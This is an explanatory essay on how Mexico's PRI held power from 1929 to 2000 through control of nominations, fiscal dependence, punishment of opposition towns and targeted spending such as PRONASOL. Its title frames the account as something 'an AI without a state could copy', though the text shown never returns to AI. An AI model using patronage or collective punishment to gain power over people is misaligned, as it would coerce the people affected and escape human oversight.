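# How Mexico's PRI held power through patronage and punishment, and what an AI without a state could copy

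## What was the PRI and how was Mexico governed under it?

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (Partido Revolucionario Institucional, PRI) is a Mexican political party that held the presidency from 1929 to 2000, at first under two earlier names. It also held every state governorship for sixty of those years, and for nearly the whole period it had a majority in Congress and ran the great majority of town halls. Throughout, Mexico held elections on schedule, with other parties on the ballot, and from 1934 a new president took office every six years. In *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), Magaloni counts only three autocratic regimes of the twentieth century that lasted longer: the True Whig Party's in Liberia and the communist parties' in Mongolia and the Soviet Union.

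### A pact among generals

The party came out of the Mexican Revolution, which began in 1910 as a revolt against Porfirio Díaz, who had kept himself in the presidency for more than thirty years. The rebels' slogan was *sufragio efectivo, no reelección* (a vote that counts and no re-election), and the constitution they wrote in 1917 barred presidents from serving twice. But they had no settled way of passing the office from one president to the next. In 1920 three generals from the northern state of Sonora, Álvaro Obregón, Plutarco Elías Calles and Adolfo de la Huerta, overthrew a president who was trying to install his own successor. Obregón then governed for four years. When he backed Calles to follow him, de la Huerta led part of the army in a failed revolt. Under Calles, Congress amended the constitution to let a former president return after a term away. Obregón won the 1928 election,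 but a Catholic militant shot him dead that July, before he could take office.

Calles could not succeed himself, and no other general could have taken the presidency without a fight. On 1 September 1928, in his last address to Congress, he announced that he would not return to office and that Mexico should move from rule by caudillos (military strongmen) to rule by institutions. He urged about thirty leading generals to accept a civilian as interim president, and on 4 March 1929 he founded the National Revolutionary Party (PNR), which brought the revolutionary commanders, local bosses and many regional parties into one organisation. General José Gonzalo Escobar, who rejected this arrangement, had begun a rebellion the day before. Calles, as minister of war, crushed it and used it to remove officers whose loyalty he doubted.

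Magaloni describes the party as a collusive agreement among its members to divide the benefits of power and prevent any one man from taking them all. They enforced it by holding elections on fixed dates and making sure the president left on time. In her account, Obregón's murder gave politicians something to rally around against the next would-be dictator. They drew that lesson afterwards; the killer himself acted from religious motives, during a war between the government and Catholic rebels.

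In its first years, the pact did not prevent personal rule. Calles, known as the *Jefe Máximo* (supreme chief), dominated three presidents in a row, one of whom resigned in protest in 1932. The last candidate he chose, General Lázaro Cárdenas, won the 1934 election, removed Calles's allies from their posts and put Calles on a plane to the United States in April 1936. Americas Quarterly's *In Mexico, the Presidential “Dedazo” Is Weaker Than It Seems* (2024) traces the system's working rule to this expulsion, after which a president could choose his successor provided that he gave up power when he left office.

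Cárdenas also changed the party's structure. The PNR had been a club of leaders, and in 1938 he refounded it as the Party of the Mexican Revolution (PRM), a mass party built on occupational sectors that included organised workers and peasants. The party changed less in January 1946, when it took the name PRI. It had already been moving to the right since Cárdenas left office in 1940, and the organisation he had built stayed largely in place. Its candidate that year, Miguel Alemán, was the first in an unbroken line of civilian presidents, so the soldiers' pact continued after soldiers stopped holding the presidency.

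### Where power lay

On paper Mexico was a federation. By the party's last decades in power, it had a federal government, 31 states with their own governors and legislatures, and about 2,400 municipalities, each with an elected mayor and council. The capital was a separate Federal District, whose head the president appointed until 1997. Municipalities were responsible for the services people notice most, such as water, drainage, refuse, markets and local police, but had little money of their own to pay for them. According to Gutiérrez González's *United Mexican States*, the federal government collected the most important taxes and passed shares down, while state legislatures set the rates even for the property tax that municipalities could levy. A mayor therefore usually needed the goodwill of state or federal officials to pave a road or lay a pipe.

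This made patronage possible on a very large scale. Patronage means giving public jobs, contracts and funds in return for political support, and a party that controls all three levels of government can offer or withhold them almost anywhere.

Weldon (2012) writes in *Political Sources of Presidencialismo in Mexico* that the president appeared to wield wider powers than any other in Latin America and dominated both Congress and the courts. Scholars disagree about how far the constitution gave him those powers. Gutiérrez González argues that the constitution itself made the other branches subservient to the executive. The jurist Serrano Migallón traces what Mexican lawyers call the president's "metaconstitutional" powers, those found in no article of the text, to the workings of the political system. Later history favours the second view. As Pou (2021) stresses in *The Constitution of Mexico*,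 the country became a democracy without replacing the constitution of 1917. Although Congress amended it heavily, the presidency remained strong on paper, but the president no longer headed a single party that controlled everything else.

The most valuable of the unwritten powers was control of nominations. Where the PRI's candidate was nearly certain to win, whoever chose the candidate effectively chose the officeholder. Presidents chose their own successors, a practice Mexicans call the *dedazo*, or "big finger", and according to the Los Angeles Times's *Adios al Dedazo?*, they chose the party's other major candidates too. Several ministers would compete for months to show loyalty and competence without openly campaigning. The losers learned the result at the *destape*, or unveiling, and were expected to applaud. Latinoamérica21's *The new unwritten rules of presidential succession in Mexico*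 adds that outsiders had no chance and that closeness to the president helped but did not guarantee selection.

Other powerful groups could influence the president's choice of successor. In 1940 Cárdenas would have preferred the left-winger Francisco Múgica, but business, conservatives and state governors pushed for someone safer, and he settled on General Manuel Ávila Camacho. Presidents were very reluctant to give up this power. By 1993 even Fidel Velázquez, the 93-year-old head of the party's labour wing, was calling for a more democratic method, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Enthronement or Election in Mexico?* (1993). President Carlos Salinas had himself talked of primaries, but he chose the party's candidate for 1994, and when an assassin killed that man, he chose the replacement, Ernesto Zedillo.

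### How a president removed a governor

Governors had their own voters, police and budgets, and might have become rivals to the president. A president could remove one with the Senate's help. The constitution allowed the Senate to declare that the "powers" of a state, meaning its governor, legislature and courts, had disappeared, and then to appoint a provisional governor from names the president supplied. The framers meant this for states where government had collapsed. *La desaparición de poderes en México y su puesta en práctica* (Gutiérrez Márquez, 2017) cites a list of 62 cases between 1917 and 1975. Some of these predate the PRI, which inherited the practice.

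The last case on the list, in the state of Hidalgo in 1975, is the clearest example of its use against a disobedient politician. The outgoing governor, Manuel Sánchez Vite, secured the PRI nomination for his own physician, Otoniel Miranda, against the wishes of President Luis Echeverría. Miranda won easily. When he took office on 1 April, with Echeverría in the audience, he used his speech to blame Hidalgo's land conflicts on corrupt federal officials. Before the month was out, the national leaders of the peasants' confederation, the teachers' union and the party's middle-class organisation had disowned or dismissed their Hidalgo leaderships, which were loyal to Sánchez Vite. A crowd of peasants, many from other states, occupied the government palace while police and soldiers stood by. On 29 April the commission that acts for Congress during its recess voted unanimously that Hidalgo's powers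 had disappeared. The president's list of three candidates to replace Miranda arrived at 7:05 that evening, and the new governor took the oath the same night. Neither Miranda nor Sánchez Vite ever faced a formal investigation for the grave crimes alleged against them, which suggests that the allegations had mattered little.

A president could also remove a governor to calm unrest rather than to settle a score. In Guerrero in 1960, a mass movement rose against Governor Raúl Caballero Aburto, a general whose accusers sent the Senate a list of 35 people murdered since 1957. President Adolfo López Mateos removed him once he could no longer keep order, but only after heavy loss of life. In this case the removal procedure worked as a safety valve, because people with a grievance against a PRI governor appealed to a PRI president. Congress passed a law regulating the procedure in 1978, and Gutiérrez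 Márquez found no use of it since, but presidents continued to remove governors by other means.

### The ban on re-election

Governors, like presidents, served a single six-year term. A 1933 reform closed the loophole that Obregón had used and barred members of Congress, state legislators and mayors from serving consecutive terms. The same year, Congress lengthened deputies' terms from two years to three, according to its Servicio de Investigación y Análisis (2000).

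The ban on reelection limited the president's power, but lower down it had nearly the opposite effect. A deputy who can run again has reason to please the voters of his district, and if they like him enough he can defy his party. A Mexican deputy had to leave his seat after three years, however well he had served his voters. His next post, whether a Senate seat, a governorship or a ministry job, depended on the people who controlled nominations and appointments, and ultimately on the president, so he voted as the president wished.

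The ban, which was written into the constitution, also guaranteed regular vacancies. Every three or six years whole layers of office emptied at once, so someone passed over this time could reasonably hope for a job the next. Reuter argues more generally in *The Origins of Dominant Parties* that when a party distributes careers by known rules, those who serve it loyally can expect to keep sharing in the benefits, which gives them a stake in the regime.

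The party applied the same logic to outsiders through co-optation, which means winning over a challenger with office, money or concessions. This was easier than imprisoning challengers and less likely to produce martyrs. Pou lists co-optation, along with power-sharing and the planned circulation of elites, among the practices that replaced real political competition.

### What kind of regime it was

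Observers long disagreed about what to call this system. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset included Mexico in his short list of democracies in the developing world. Political scientists now generally call the PRI a hegemonic party, meaning one that allows elections and legal opponents but makes sure it does not lose power.

The most precise criteria come from Greene (2007), in *Creating Competition*, whose own term is "dominant party". He asks whether elections are meaningful, which requires that:

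- voters regularly choose the chief executive, and a legislature that the executive cannot dismiss;
- all opposition forces may form parties and compete;
- the ruling party does not persistently use fraud to change who wins.

A one-party state such as the Soviet Union fails this test. Greene then asks whether elections are fair. In a dominant party system they are not, because the ruling party has far more money and penalizes opposition. Finally, in a presidential system, the party must hold the presidency and an absolute majority in the legislature for at least twenty years or four elections in a row. He finds sixteen dominant party systems in the world.

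Several were democracies, and Greene includes among them Japan under the Liberal Democrats from 1955 to 1993 and Sweden under the Social Democrats from 1936 to 1976. Joining the opposition in those countries could end a person's career. In Mexico it could also lead to a beating or worse, and Greene classes the PRI's rule as authoritarian because of this threat of repression.

Mexico fits the criteria imperfectly. The government banned the Communist Party in 1930, for instance. Electoral fraud is a harder problem. The PRI stole local elections and certainly cheated in the 1988 presidential election, although Magaloni sees no way to establish whether it would have lost an honest count. But she argues that fraud cannot have been the regime's main support. Before the 1982 economic crisis, the party won most contests by huge margins, and in much of the countryside the opposition did not even field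 candidates, so ballot stuffing only widened the margin of victory.

Magaloni thinks the PRI had practical reasons to hold elections, beyond the common explanation that they provided a democratic façade. In her account, elections let the party share out posts among its politicians and reward those who could bring out a crowd. Large victories discouraged ambitious members from splitting away. The party also learned from the returns where its supporters and opponents lived. Opponents who could win a few seats in the legislature had something to lose by taking up arms. The pact of 1929 explains only the rotation of presidents, which did not require rival parties. The other uses of elections are needed to explain why the PRI tolerated opponents.

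### The losses, and what needs explaining

The party's monopoly ended in stages. In 1989 it lost a governorship for the first time, in Baja California, to the National Action Party (PAN), a right-wing party founded fifty years earlier. In 1997 it lost its majority in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, and Greene dates the end of its dominance to that year. In 2000 the PAN's Vicente Fox won the presidency, and the PRI handed over power peacefully.

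That leaves two questions. The first is why voters complied for so long, including many who thought badly of the government. In 1994, after a decade that had included the worst economic crisis since the Great Depression, 43 percent of the voters who judged the PRI's economic record most harshly still planned to vote for it, according to survey research that Greene cites. The second is why challengers stayed weak or divided when the law allowed them to organise and so many people were dissatisfied.

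## Why would people who preferred the opposition vote for the PRI?

In 1994, 43 percent of the PRI's harshest critics still planned to vote for it, according to Magaloni's 1997 work. They did not fit a common theory of elections, in which voters vote a government out if they think its record is bad. Greene compares this with a similar result from Taiwan, where 51 percent of the voters who thought worst of how the ruling Kuomintang dealt with China, a central issue in the island's politics, still planned to vote for it in 1996.

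*Tragic Brilliance* (Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast 2008) explains how voting for the PRI can be sensible for people who prefer the opposition. In the paper's model, the PRI threatens to cut public funds to any locality that elects the opposition, so these people vote for the PRI to keep the money coming. The title refers to the position of citizens whose own votes help keep a regime they dislike in power.

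### The punishment game

*The Performance and Stability of Federalism, Mexican Style* (Weingast 2003) goes through the model step by step. A town is about to elect a mayor, and its voters are ranked from the PRI's most devoted supporters to its firmest opponents. The middle voter is pivotal, because whichever party gets her vote wins the town. She would rather have an opposition mayor, but she also wants the roads mended, and the town cannot pay for much by itself. The PRI controlled the higher levels of government, which provided 80 percent of local government money on average, according to an article from the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre where Weingast is a senior fellow.

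The pivotal voter first chooses a party. After seeing the result, the PRI government either funds the town in full or cuts its funds, so there are four possible outcomes. In an example with invented numbers, full funding is worth 100 to her, reduced funding is worth 60, and having the opposition in the town hall is worth another 30.

| The town elects | The government then | Worth to the pivotal voter | Her ranking | The PRI's ranking |
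|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRI | pays in full | 100 | 2nd | 1st |
| PRI | cuts funds | 60 | 4th | 2nd |
| Opposition | pays in full | 130 | 1st | 4th |
| Opposition | cuts funds | 90 | 3rd | 3rd |

Weingast assumes that the PRI would rather fund the towns that support it than take their votes and give them nothing, because elections recur and a town that got nothing for its loyalty would stop being loyal. The party's least preferred outcome is funding a town that has voted it out.

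We can solve the game by working backward from the government's choice. After the election, the government will fund a PRI mayor and cut an opposition mayor's funds, because it prefers to do so in each case. The pivotal voter can predict this before she votes, so she knows she can't have her favourite outcome, an opposition mayor with full funding. She has to choose between a PRI mayor with funding, worth 100 to her, and an opposition mayor without it, worth 90, so she votes for the PRI.

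More generally, let R be the value of the funds that a loyal town receives, P the value of what a punished town receives, and V the value to the pivotal voter of being governed by the opposition. Loyalty gives her R and defection gives her P + V, so she stays loyal as long as

R − P > V.

In the example, the gap in funds is 40 and the change of party is worth only 30. The PRI could satisfy this condition without governing well, as long as towns would lose a lot by leaving. It could ensure that as easily by making P small as by making R large. Weingast thinks this explains a good deal about how Mexico was organised, including the centralised tax system and the heavy controls on business. He applies the same game to firms, which could lose subsidies and protection from imports, and to politicians, who could lose their next promotion.

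Under the same condition, a town could escape if it raised enough money from its own residents under an opposition mayor. If it raised 20, defection would be worth 60 + 30 + 20 = 110, while loyalty would still be worth only 100. This assumes that a PRI mayor couldn't collect the same 20, which Weingast justifies by arguing that people pay local taxes and fees more willingly when they get decent services in return. His example is Ciudad Juárez, a city on the United States border that elected a PAN government in 1983. Drawing on research by the political scientist Victoria Rodríguez, he reports that the city's own revenue rose by 300 percent in 1984. Within a few years, the city went from getting about 70 percent of its revenue from the state to raising over 70 percent itself.

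### The secret ballot

A secret ballot protects a voter by hiding her choice from anyone who might punish her for it. It gives little protection against a threat to punish her whole town. Officials have to publish the count to declare a winner, so the PRI could see how a town voted without using informers. Magaloni argues that the party used election returns to direct money towards places that supported it and away from places that did not.

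Punishing whole towns is crude, though. A loyal PRI voter in a town that defects loses her paved road along with everyone else, and an opponent in a loyal town gets one. It also leaves a gap in the theory, because one vote is very unlikely to decide the result in a town of several thousand voters, so a person who is angry with the government can vote against it at almost no risk to the town's budget. A voter who calculates carefully would still consider the rare case where her vote is decisive, since only then does it matter, and would prefer 100 to 90. But plenty of people vote to express what they feel. For these voters the party needed some hold over individuals, and it had ways of checking on them too.

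### Why the towns did not leave together

So far we have assumed that the PRI controls the national government. It is harder to explain why voters across the country did not remove it. Suppose that most towns and congressional districts switch to the opposition at once. The PRI then loses the national government, and with it the power to punish anybody. Each pivotal voter gets both full funding and the party she wanted, worth 130 in total.

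Every town would be better off at 130 than at 100, but a town that defects alone drops to 90, so none wants to go first. This is a coordination problem, in which each town does best by doing what it expects the others to do. It is a Nash equilibrium for all the towns to stay loyal, and also for all of them to defect, meaning that in either case no town can gain by changing course alone. Which one a country ends up in depends on what people expect of each other, so a regime that most people dislike can last as long as they expect it to survive.

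Weingast does not use probabilities, but we can use the invented numbers to calculate how confident a town must be that others will defect for defecting to be the better choice. Let p be the chance that enough other towns will defect to change the national government. Defecting is worth 130 with probability p and 90 otherwise, for an expected value of 90 + 40p. If a new government would fund all towns alike, staying with the PRI is worth 100 either way, so the town does better by defecting if p is above one in four. If the new government would instead cut off towns that had stayed with the PRI, the threshold falls to one in eight.

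The PRI therefore had good reason to make its defeat look nearly impossible. Magaloni describes how it painted streets and towns in the party's colours, filled its rallies, and turned out large numbers of voters. In her view, this display kept ambitious politicians in the party and also discouraged the public from swinging behind the opposition, which in the example means it kept p low.

The opposition's divisions also helped the PRI. Voters who wanted the PRI out had to agree on a replacement, but the PAN was on the right and the strongest challenge in 1988 came from the left. In the official count of that year's presidential election, Carlos Salinas of the PRI won 50.7 percent of the vote. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former PRI politician and the son of President Lázaro Cárdenas, won 32.5 percent, and most of the rest went to the PAN. Fraud makes the figures unreliable, but the vote against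 the PRI was clearly split. The split became permanent the next year, when Cárdenas's coalition became the Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD).

### Tipping

When expectations shift, they can shift fast, because each town that leaves, or seems about to, makes leaving safer for the next. The country can go from near-universal loyalty to mass defection in a few years, a process called tipping. Weingast argues that tipping requires an unusual event that everybody notices and knows the others have noticed. A financial crisis is one such event, and it also shrinks the rewards for loyalty. If the treasury can pay loyal towns only 85 instead of 100, a town does better to defect for 90 even if it expects no other town to follow.

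The Hoover Institution article finds this pattern in Mexico's election results. The opposition won about 3 percent of municipal races in the early 1980s, about 20 percent after 1995, and about 40 percent by the early 2000s. In the single-member districts that elect most of the lower house, its share of seats rose from around 8 percent in 1994 to nearly 50 percent in 1997. Between those two elections, the peso collapsed in December 1994 and Mexico went through a severe recession.

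The rapid change in Congress does not prove that voters were watching each other, because a crisis that hurts everyone at the same time could turn each of them against the government separately. Vote totals do not distinguish a voter who switched in 1997 because she had lost her job from one who switched because she expected her neighbours to. Telling them apart would require evidence of what voters expected others to do.

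There is better evidence on which towns left the PRI first. Under the model, the first to defect while the PRI still held the central government should have been towns that would benefit even if no others followed. Weingast reports a statistical test, from his work with Diaz-Cayeros and Magaloni, of which party governed each municipality in 1995. Municipalities were more likely to have an opposition government if their state traded more with the rest of the world or if a larger share of their people lived in the United States. The effect of trade was clearest for the PAN, while the PRD gained mainly in places with many migrants. Both trade and the money migrants sent home gave local economies income that did not come from the central government.

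The test controlled for wealth, literacy, region and how rural a municipality was, so the result does not just reflect the PAN's strength in the richer north. But besides sending money, migrants may have told their relatives what it was like to live under a government that loses elections, which could have turned the relatives against the PRI even if the town's finances had not changed.

### Doubts about the alternative

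The punishment game fits a mayoral election much better than a presidential one. Voters in a mayoral election can replace the mayor but not the national government, so they still have to deal with a PRI president afterwards. A voter whose ballot decided a presidential election would remove the government that does the punishing, so under the model she would have nothing to fear from it and should vote for whoever she likes best. But the 43 percent were talking about a presidential vote.

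*How Voters Choose and Mass Coordination Dilemmas*, a chapter of Magaloni's 2006 book, offers a different reason, based on data on individual voters from the elections of 1994, 1997 and 2000. It finds that voters re-elected the PRI in 1994 because they still thought it more capable of managing the economy in the years ahead, as they had in 1988 and 1991. They had a very low opinion of its economic record. Some commentators had taken the win as a reward for that record, since the government seemed to have brought stability and people were buying more, although there was hardly any growth.

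That belief makes more sense given that no other party had ever run the country. A voter could be sure that the PRI had caused a crisis and still be unsure whether the PAN would do better. The PRI's control of money helped keep her unsure. Weingast points out that even an opposition politician who won a state had little freedom to try different policies there, and so little chance to show the rest of the country that they worked.

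Violence in 1994 gave cautious voters another reason to hesitate before voting for the opposition. In January the Zapatistas, a mostly indigenous rebel army, rose up in the southern state of Chiapas, and in March an assassin killed the PRI's presidential candidate, Luis Donaldo Colosio. A voter who feared disorder might stay with the party she knew even if she disliked its record and her town had no funds to lose. Magaloni describes the 1994 election as unique because it took place amid such turmoil, so it is a poor guide to how much fear mattered in other elections.

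Distrust of the opposition could also make it cheaper for the PRI to keep voters loyal, because a smaller gap in local funds was enough. In the condition R − P > V, doubts about the opposition lower V, the value the pivotal voter places on being governed by it. If V falls from 30 to, say, 10, a gap of 15 is enough to keep her loyal, where before it would have taken more than 30.

The two motives are hard to separate in a survey. Someone who tells an interviewer that the PRI is more capable may mean that it has better economists, or that PRI mayors get roads built, which would be true because the government paid for their roads.

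Many Mexicans stopped identifying with the PRI without attaching themselves to another party. Greene's book *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007) shows the PRI's solid supporters falling from 60 percent of the electorate in 1983 to 32 percent in the late 1990s, while the share of independents rose to over 35 percent. "Preferred the opposition" is too strong a description of these voters, because they were available to another party but not committed to one.

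### How much the threat can explain

Weingast's own figures show that the party was dominant before the fiscal system on which the threat depended was in place. Between 1947 and 1953, 17 states gave up much of their power to tax in return for a share of federal revenue, and the other 14 held out until 1972. State taxes still brought in 45 percent of the states' revenue from 1970 to 1972, but only 3 percent from 1981 to 1994. So the states depended less on the centre in the decades when the PRI won nearly everything than in the years when it began to lose.

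One reasonable reply is that the figures are for states, and municipalities may have been poor and dependent much earlier. Another is that the government could also withhold jobs, credit and import permits. But the simplest is that the economy grew quickly from about 1950 to 1970, and the PRI did not need to threaten people who were content to vote for it. If that is right, the punishment game better explains how the PRI held on to voters after 1982, when its economic record was poor, than how it won huge majorities in good times.

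The model requires voters to have known about the threat, but the evidence Weingast gives comes from budgets, election returns and case studies, and includes no survey that asked people whether they expected their town to suffer. When a threat works, people seldom see it carried out. The opposition won only 3 percent of municipal races in the early 1980s, so most Mexicans had no punished town nearby to learn from. They may have heard about the danger from PRI candidates, who had good reason to mention it, or they may have assumed, without any explicit threat, that a mayor needed allies higher in government.

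The party probably punished towns that elected the opposition in order to deter others. Cutting a town's funds after the election couldn't change the result and might only make the residents angrier. But if the government had kept paying, voters elsewhere would have learned that they could defect without losing funds. Weingast adds that the PRI did not want a successful opposition government anywhere, and a mayor without money would struggle to run one. Cutting funds also cost the party little, because it could spend the savings in towns that had stayed loyal.

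Still, parties in competitive democracies often do the opposite and spend most on places that could go either way, so the PRI might have tried to buy back a town it had lost. The model rules this out by assuming that paying a defector is the party's least preferred outcome, but this assumption leads to a prediction that can be tested against budgets. A party that punished defection would cut funds only to the towns it had lost and treat narrow wins much like landslides, whereas a party courting swing voters would give the most to towns it had barely won.

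## Did the government really punish towns that voted against it?

A government can punish a town by cutting its funds only if the town has little money of its own. The states' own taxes fell from 45 percent of their revenue to 3 percent in two steps, after changes to the revenue-sharing system in 1972 and 1980. Weingast takes these figures from a study he wrote with Careaga. He also gives a second measure, which presumably counts fees and other income as well as taxes. By that measure, states raised about 60 percent of their revenue themselves in the 1970s and about 30 percent in the 1980s. By either measure, the states lost at least half of their financial independence in about a decade.

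The states agreed to this because the centre offered them more money than they gave up. The first to accept were poor, with an average output per head of 5,600 pesos in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the states that held out. Governors also gained politically, since they could hand out money without taxing anyone for it and could blame Mexico City when things went wrong. In *Fiscal Decentralization*, Garman, Haggard and Willis (2001) suggest another reason, which is that governors side with the president on money when he controls their careers, as he did in the PRI.

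Towns also depended on federal transfers. In 2001, just after the PRI lost the presidency, federal money made up 69 percent of municipal revenue and 85 percent of state revenue, according to figures cited in Zhu's undergraduate thesis.

A government can punish a town that depends on its money only if officials have some discretion over that money. A fixed formula gives a town the same amount whoever the mayor is, which is why Garman and colleagues expect governors to prefer formulas and presidents to prefer discretion. Mexico used both. The formula in use from 1995 divided money mainly by population and by how much tax each state collected, but it covered only about half of the federal money spent in the states. Officials could still play favourites with the other half, with the funds that states passed down to towns, and with when payments arrived.

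### What opposition towns received

Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues looked for punishment in the 1997 funding of 1,840 of Mexico's 2,417 municipalities. By their estimates, as Weingast reports them, municipalities that elected the PRI received an average of 132 pesos per inhabitant. Those that elected the PRD received 106, or 20 percent less, and those that elected the PAN received 95, or 28 percent less. The margin of victory made no difference, so towns that the PRI had barely held got no more than its strongholds, as the punishment game predicts.

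The sums were small. A PAN town received 37 pesos less per person each year than a PRI town. That was less than five US dollars at the time, so a town of 20,000 people that chose the PAN gave up about 90,000 dollars a year, enough to pave a few streets. The loss probably didn't keep many committed PAN supporters loyal to the PRI, but it could have swayed someone who only mildly preferred a change, and the pivotal voter is more likely to be such a person.

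Poverty could explain part of the gap without any punishment. The PAN did best in richer and more urban places, so a government that sent its money to the poor would have sent less to PAN towns anyway. But in states with a PAN governor, the gap reversed in favor of PAN towns. A town does not become poorer because its governor belongs to the PAN, so politics must account for at least some of the difference. This check rests on few cases, since the PAN held only a handful of governorships in 1997.

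The reversal also shows that governors on both sides favoured their own mayors, as politicians in many democracies do. The PRI differed in holding nearly every office with the power to do this. For most of its rule, an opposition mayor had no friendly governor or president to turn to.

The government could also hurt a mayor by paying his town late, which annual totals don't show. Victoria Rodríguez, whose research on PAN cities Weingast uses, describes how officials delayed money that already belonged to a town's budget, particularly before elections. Mexicans called this *tortuguismo*, from the word for tortoise. Prices were rising by more than 50 percent a year in the mid-1980s, so a payment that came six months late had lost a good part of its value. The PRI also used its influence over the banks to keep money from these towns, and PRI state governments held back special projects such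 as hospitals, roads and large housing schemes.

The claim that PAN towns got fewer and smaller projects comes from the PAN officials who governed them between 1983 and 1986. They had an interest in saying so, and Rodríguez writes only that the PRI "appears" to have put financial obstacles in their way. But her evidence comes from a time when the PRI's hold was much firmer than in 1997, and it describes how officials applied the pressure, which an average per inhabitant can't show.

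### Solidarity money

Most research on the politics of the PRI's spending is about one programme, the National Solidarity Programme (PRONASOL), which President Salinas launched soon after his disputed election in 1988. It spent an average of 1.18 percent of national output a year, according to Diaz-Cayeros, Estévez and Magaloni in *The Political Logic of Poverty Relief*. Communities and town halls proposed projects, and the government paid for those it chose. Dion (2000) writes in *La economía política del gasto social* that the president's office ran the programme until 1993 and distributed the federal money without congressional supervision. Salinas toured the country to attend its ceremonies. In a Los Angeles Times poll (1991), nearly a third of Mexicans said they or their families had benefited.

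The programme could also help an opposition town without helping its mayor. Molinar Horcasitas and Weldon (1994), in *Programa Nacional de Solidaridad*, report critics' complaint that the programme left out municipal authorities. If a committee built a school with money from the president, the president got the credit. States and towns also had to match the federal contribution, so opposition governments helped pay for a programme that made Salinas popular.

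Some of the money went on private benefits, such as scholarships, building materials and cheap credit, and some on public works. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues explain that private benefits give a party more control over individuals. An official can stop a family's credit when it supports a rival, but he cannot take back a road or keep the PRI's opponents from using it. To use private benefits this way, however, the party needs local intermediaries who know which families to reward. Public works are better suited to threats against a whole town, but once a road is built, the party can only threaten to withhold the next one.

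A party can still win votes with public works that it cannot take away. Moreno finds that turnout in local elections rose considerably where municipal governments invested more in local public goods, and that the PRI took most of the electoral gain. Voters may have been grateful, or may have believed that the PRI was the party that got things built. The PRI's local organisers could also have brought out voters and reminded them who had paid for the works.

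In *The Politics of Vote Buying*, Magaloni (2006) compiled the first database of what PRONASOL gave each of Mexico's more than 2,400 municipalities over the life of the programme. Earlier researchers had used totals for 31 states, which can hide which towns received the money, because a state that votes heavily for the opposition still contains many loyal towns. In the later book, she and her co-authors conclude that the PRI diverted the programme's resources to its own electoral needs, and that this defeated the aim of reducing poverty. A senior finance official told them that when the next government tried to audit PRONASOL, it found that many of the works in the programme's books were half-built or did not exist.

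### Rewarding friends or buying back deserters

"Electoral needs" could mean that the PRI rewarded places that had stayed loyal in 1988, or that it spent the most on places that had switched to Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, to win them back.

The press favoured the second account. The Los Angeles Times reported that most of the money in the programme's first year went to three of the four states Salinas had lost. The Independent found that he had gained popularity among the poor and the migrants, whose support his predecessor's government had lost. It cited Chalco, a shantytown on the edge of Mexico City that both critics and defenders of the programme liked to use as an example.

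Molinar Horcasitas and Weldon had expected the PRI to reward loyal voters. They doubted that it would pay deserters, which they call the "prodigal son" strategy, because loyal voters would learn to desert for money. They found support for both views in spending across the 31 states in 1990. Other things being equal, states where the PRI had done well in 1988 received more. But in states due to elect local officials together with Congress in 1991, spending also rose with the Cárdenas vote and fell with the PAN vote. After controlling for output and the size of the indigenous population, poorer states received less than richer ones, even though the programme was meant to fight poverty.

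They suggest that in Cárdenas's states the money went to groups that had stayed with the PRI, so that their neighbours could see what loyalty earned. This is only a hypothesis, and state totals cannot show who received the money. It also does not fully fit the Los Angeles Times's finding that some grass-roots groups that had backed Cárdenas signed up for Solidarity projects themselves. In the PAN's states, they suggest, the party's supporters were more middle-class and less likely to organise a committee and ask for a drain, which would explain the pattern without punishment. A similar explanation may hold for the poorest communities, which often lacked the organisation to apply.

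Carleton College's *PRONASOL Funding Correlations* gives figures from another study of the 31 states, which the political scientist Kathleen Bruhn published in 1996. The correlation between PRONASOL money per head and the 1988 vote was 0.27 for the PRI, −0.14 for the left and −0.07 for the PAN. (A correlation of 1 would mean that money and votes rose together in a perfect straight line, and 0 that they had no straight-line relation.) With so few states, chance could easily have produced all three. Bruhn also measured how far spending had shifted towards each state, and this shift had a correlation of 0.34 with the left's vote, which is weak but less likely to be due to chance. The two results are compatible, because older spending may have gone to the PRI's supporters while Salinas steered the new money towards Cárdenas's voters.

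Dion thinks both studies tested for the wrong kind of relationship between votes and money. She argues that the PRI spent most in closely contested states and least where the opposition was dominant, and had no reason to spend heavily where it was sure to win. If so, funding would rise and then fall as the PRI's vote increased. A straight line drawn through such data can be almost flat, so a researcher who tests only for a straight line may find no connection even if votes entirely determined funding. Dion reports a slightly curved relation in her own data. *Electoral Risk and Redistributive Politics in Mexico and the United States* also finds that PRONASOL money followed the risk of losing elections, as did federal spending under the New Deal, the American recovery programme of the 1930s.

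This may not contradict the 1997 study, in which close races brought no extra money, because the studies make different comparisons. The 1997 study compares towns by which party they had already elected. The PRONASOL studies compare states by how people voted in 1988. In 1990 the PRI still governed 30 of the 31 states, so it could still hope to keep states where many people had voted for Cárdenas. A party might reasonably spend heavily on such places while it could still keep them, and cut them off once it had lost them.

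If the PRI did that, the punishment game correctly predicts what happened to towns that elected the opposition. Its other prediction, that a hegemonic party treats all its loyal places alike, fits municipal funds in 1997 but not PRONASOL. The difference may reflect how frightened the party was. Molinar Horcasitas and Weldon cite the political scientist Barry Ames, who found that Latin American governments follow sound economic policies when they feel safe and use the budget to win votes when they don't. PRONASOL followed the worst scare in the PRI's history, in 1988.

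### Spending before elections

If a party buys votes with public money, it should spend more when an election is near. Economists call this a political business cycle, and Latin America seemed a likely place to find one because few institutions there could restrain a president. Dion reports that Karen Remmer found no such cycle in growth, inflation and similar national figures, while Ames found some evidence that government spending rose in election years. Dion thinks national figures are the wrong place to look, because no government can steer an economy precisely enough to make it boom in a chosen month, though it can choose when to open a clinic.

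The 1990 figures show something like this, since a higher vote for Cárdenas brought a state extra money only if it had local elections due the next year. According to Molinar Horcasitas and Weldon, the government worried more about losing a state than about losing Congress, and local races also put many more party workers into the field. Officials also timed late payments to PAN mayors around elections, but to opposite effect, holding money back when a mayor most needed something to show for his term.

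It is less clear whether the spending won votes. The PRI's share of the vote rose by 11 points between 1988 and 1991. Among states with local elections, it rose more where PRONASOL had spent more, but in the other states the money made no visible difference. Bruhn found no effect on the 1991 result. Even the positive finding could have another explanation. Cárdenas's support collapsed after 1988, and the PRI had the most to regain where he had been strongest. If the money went to those places, it would appear to have won back voters who were returning anyway. Lower inflation, which many observers credited to Salinas, may have helped the PRI everywhere.

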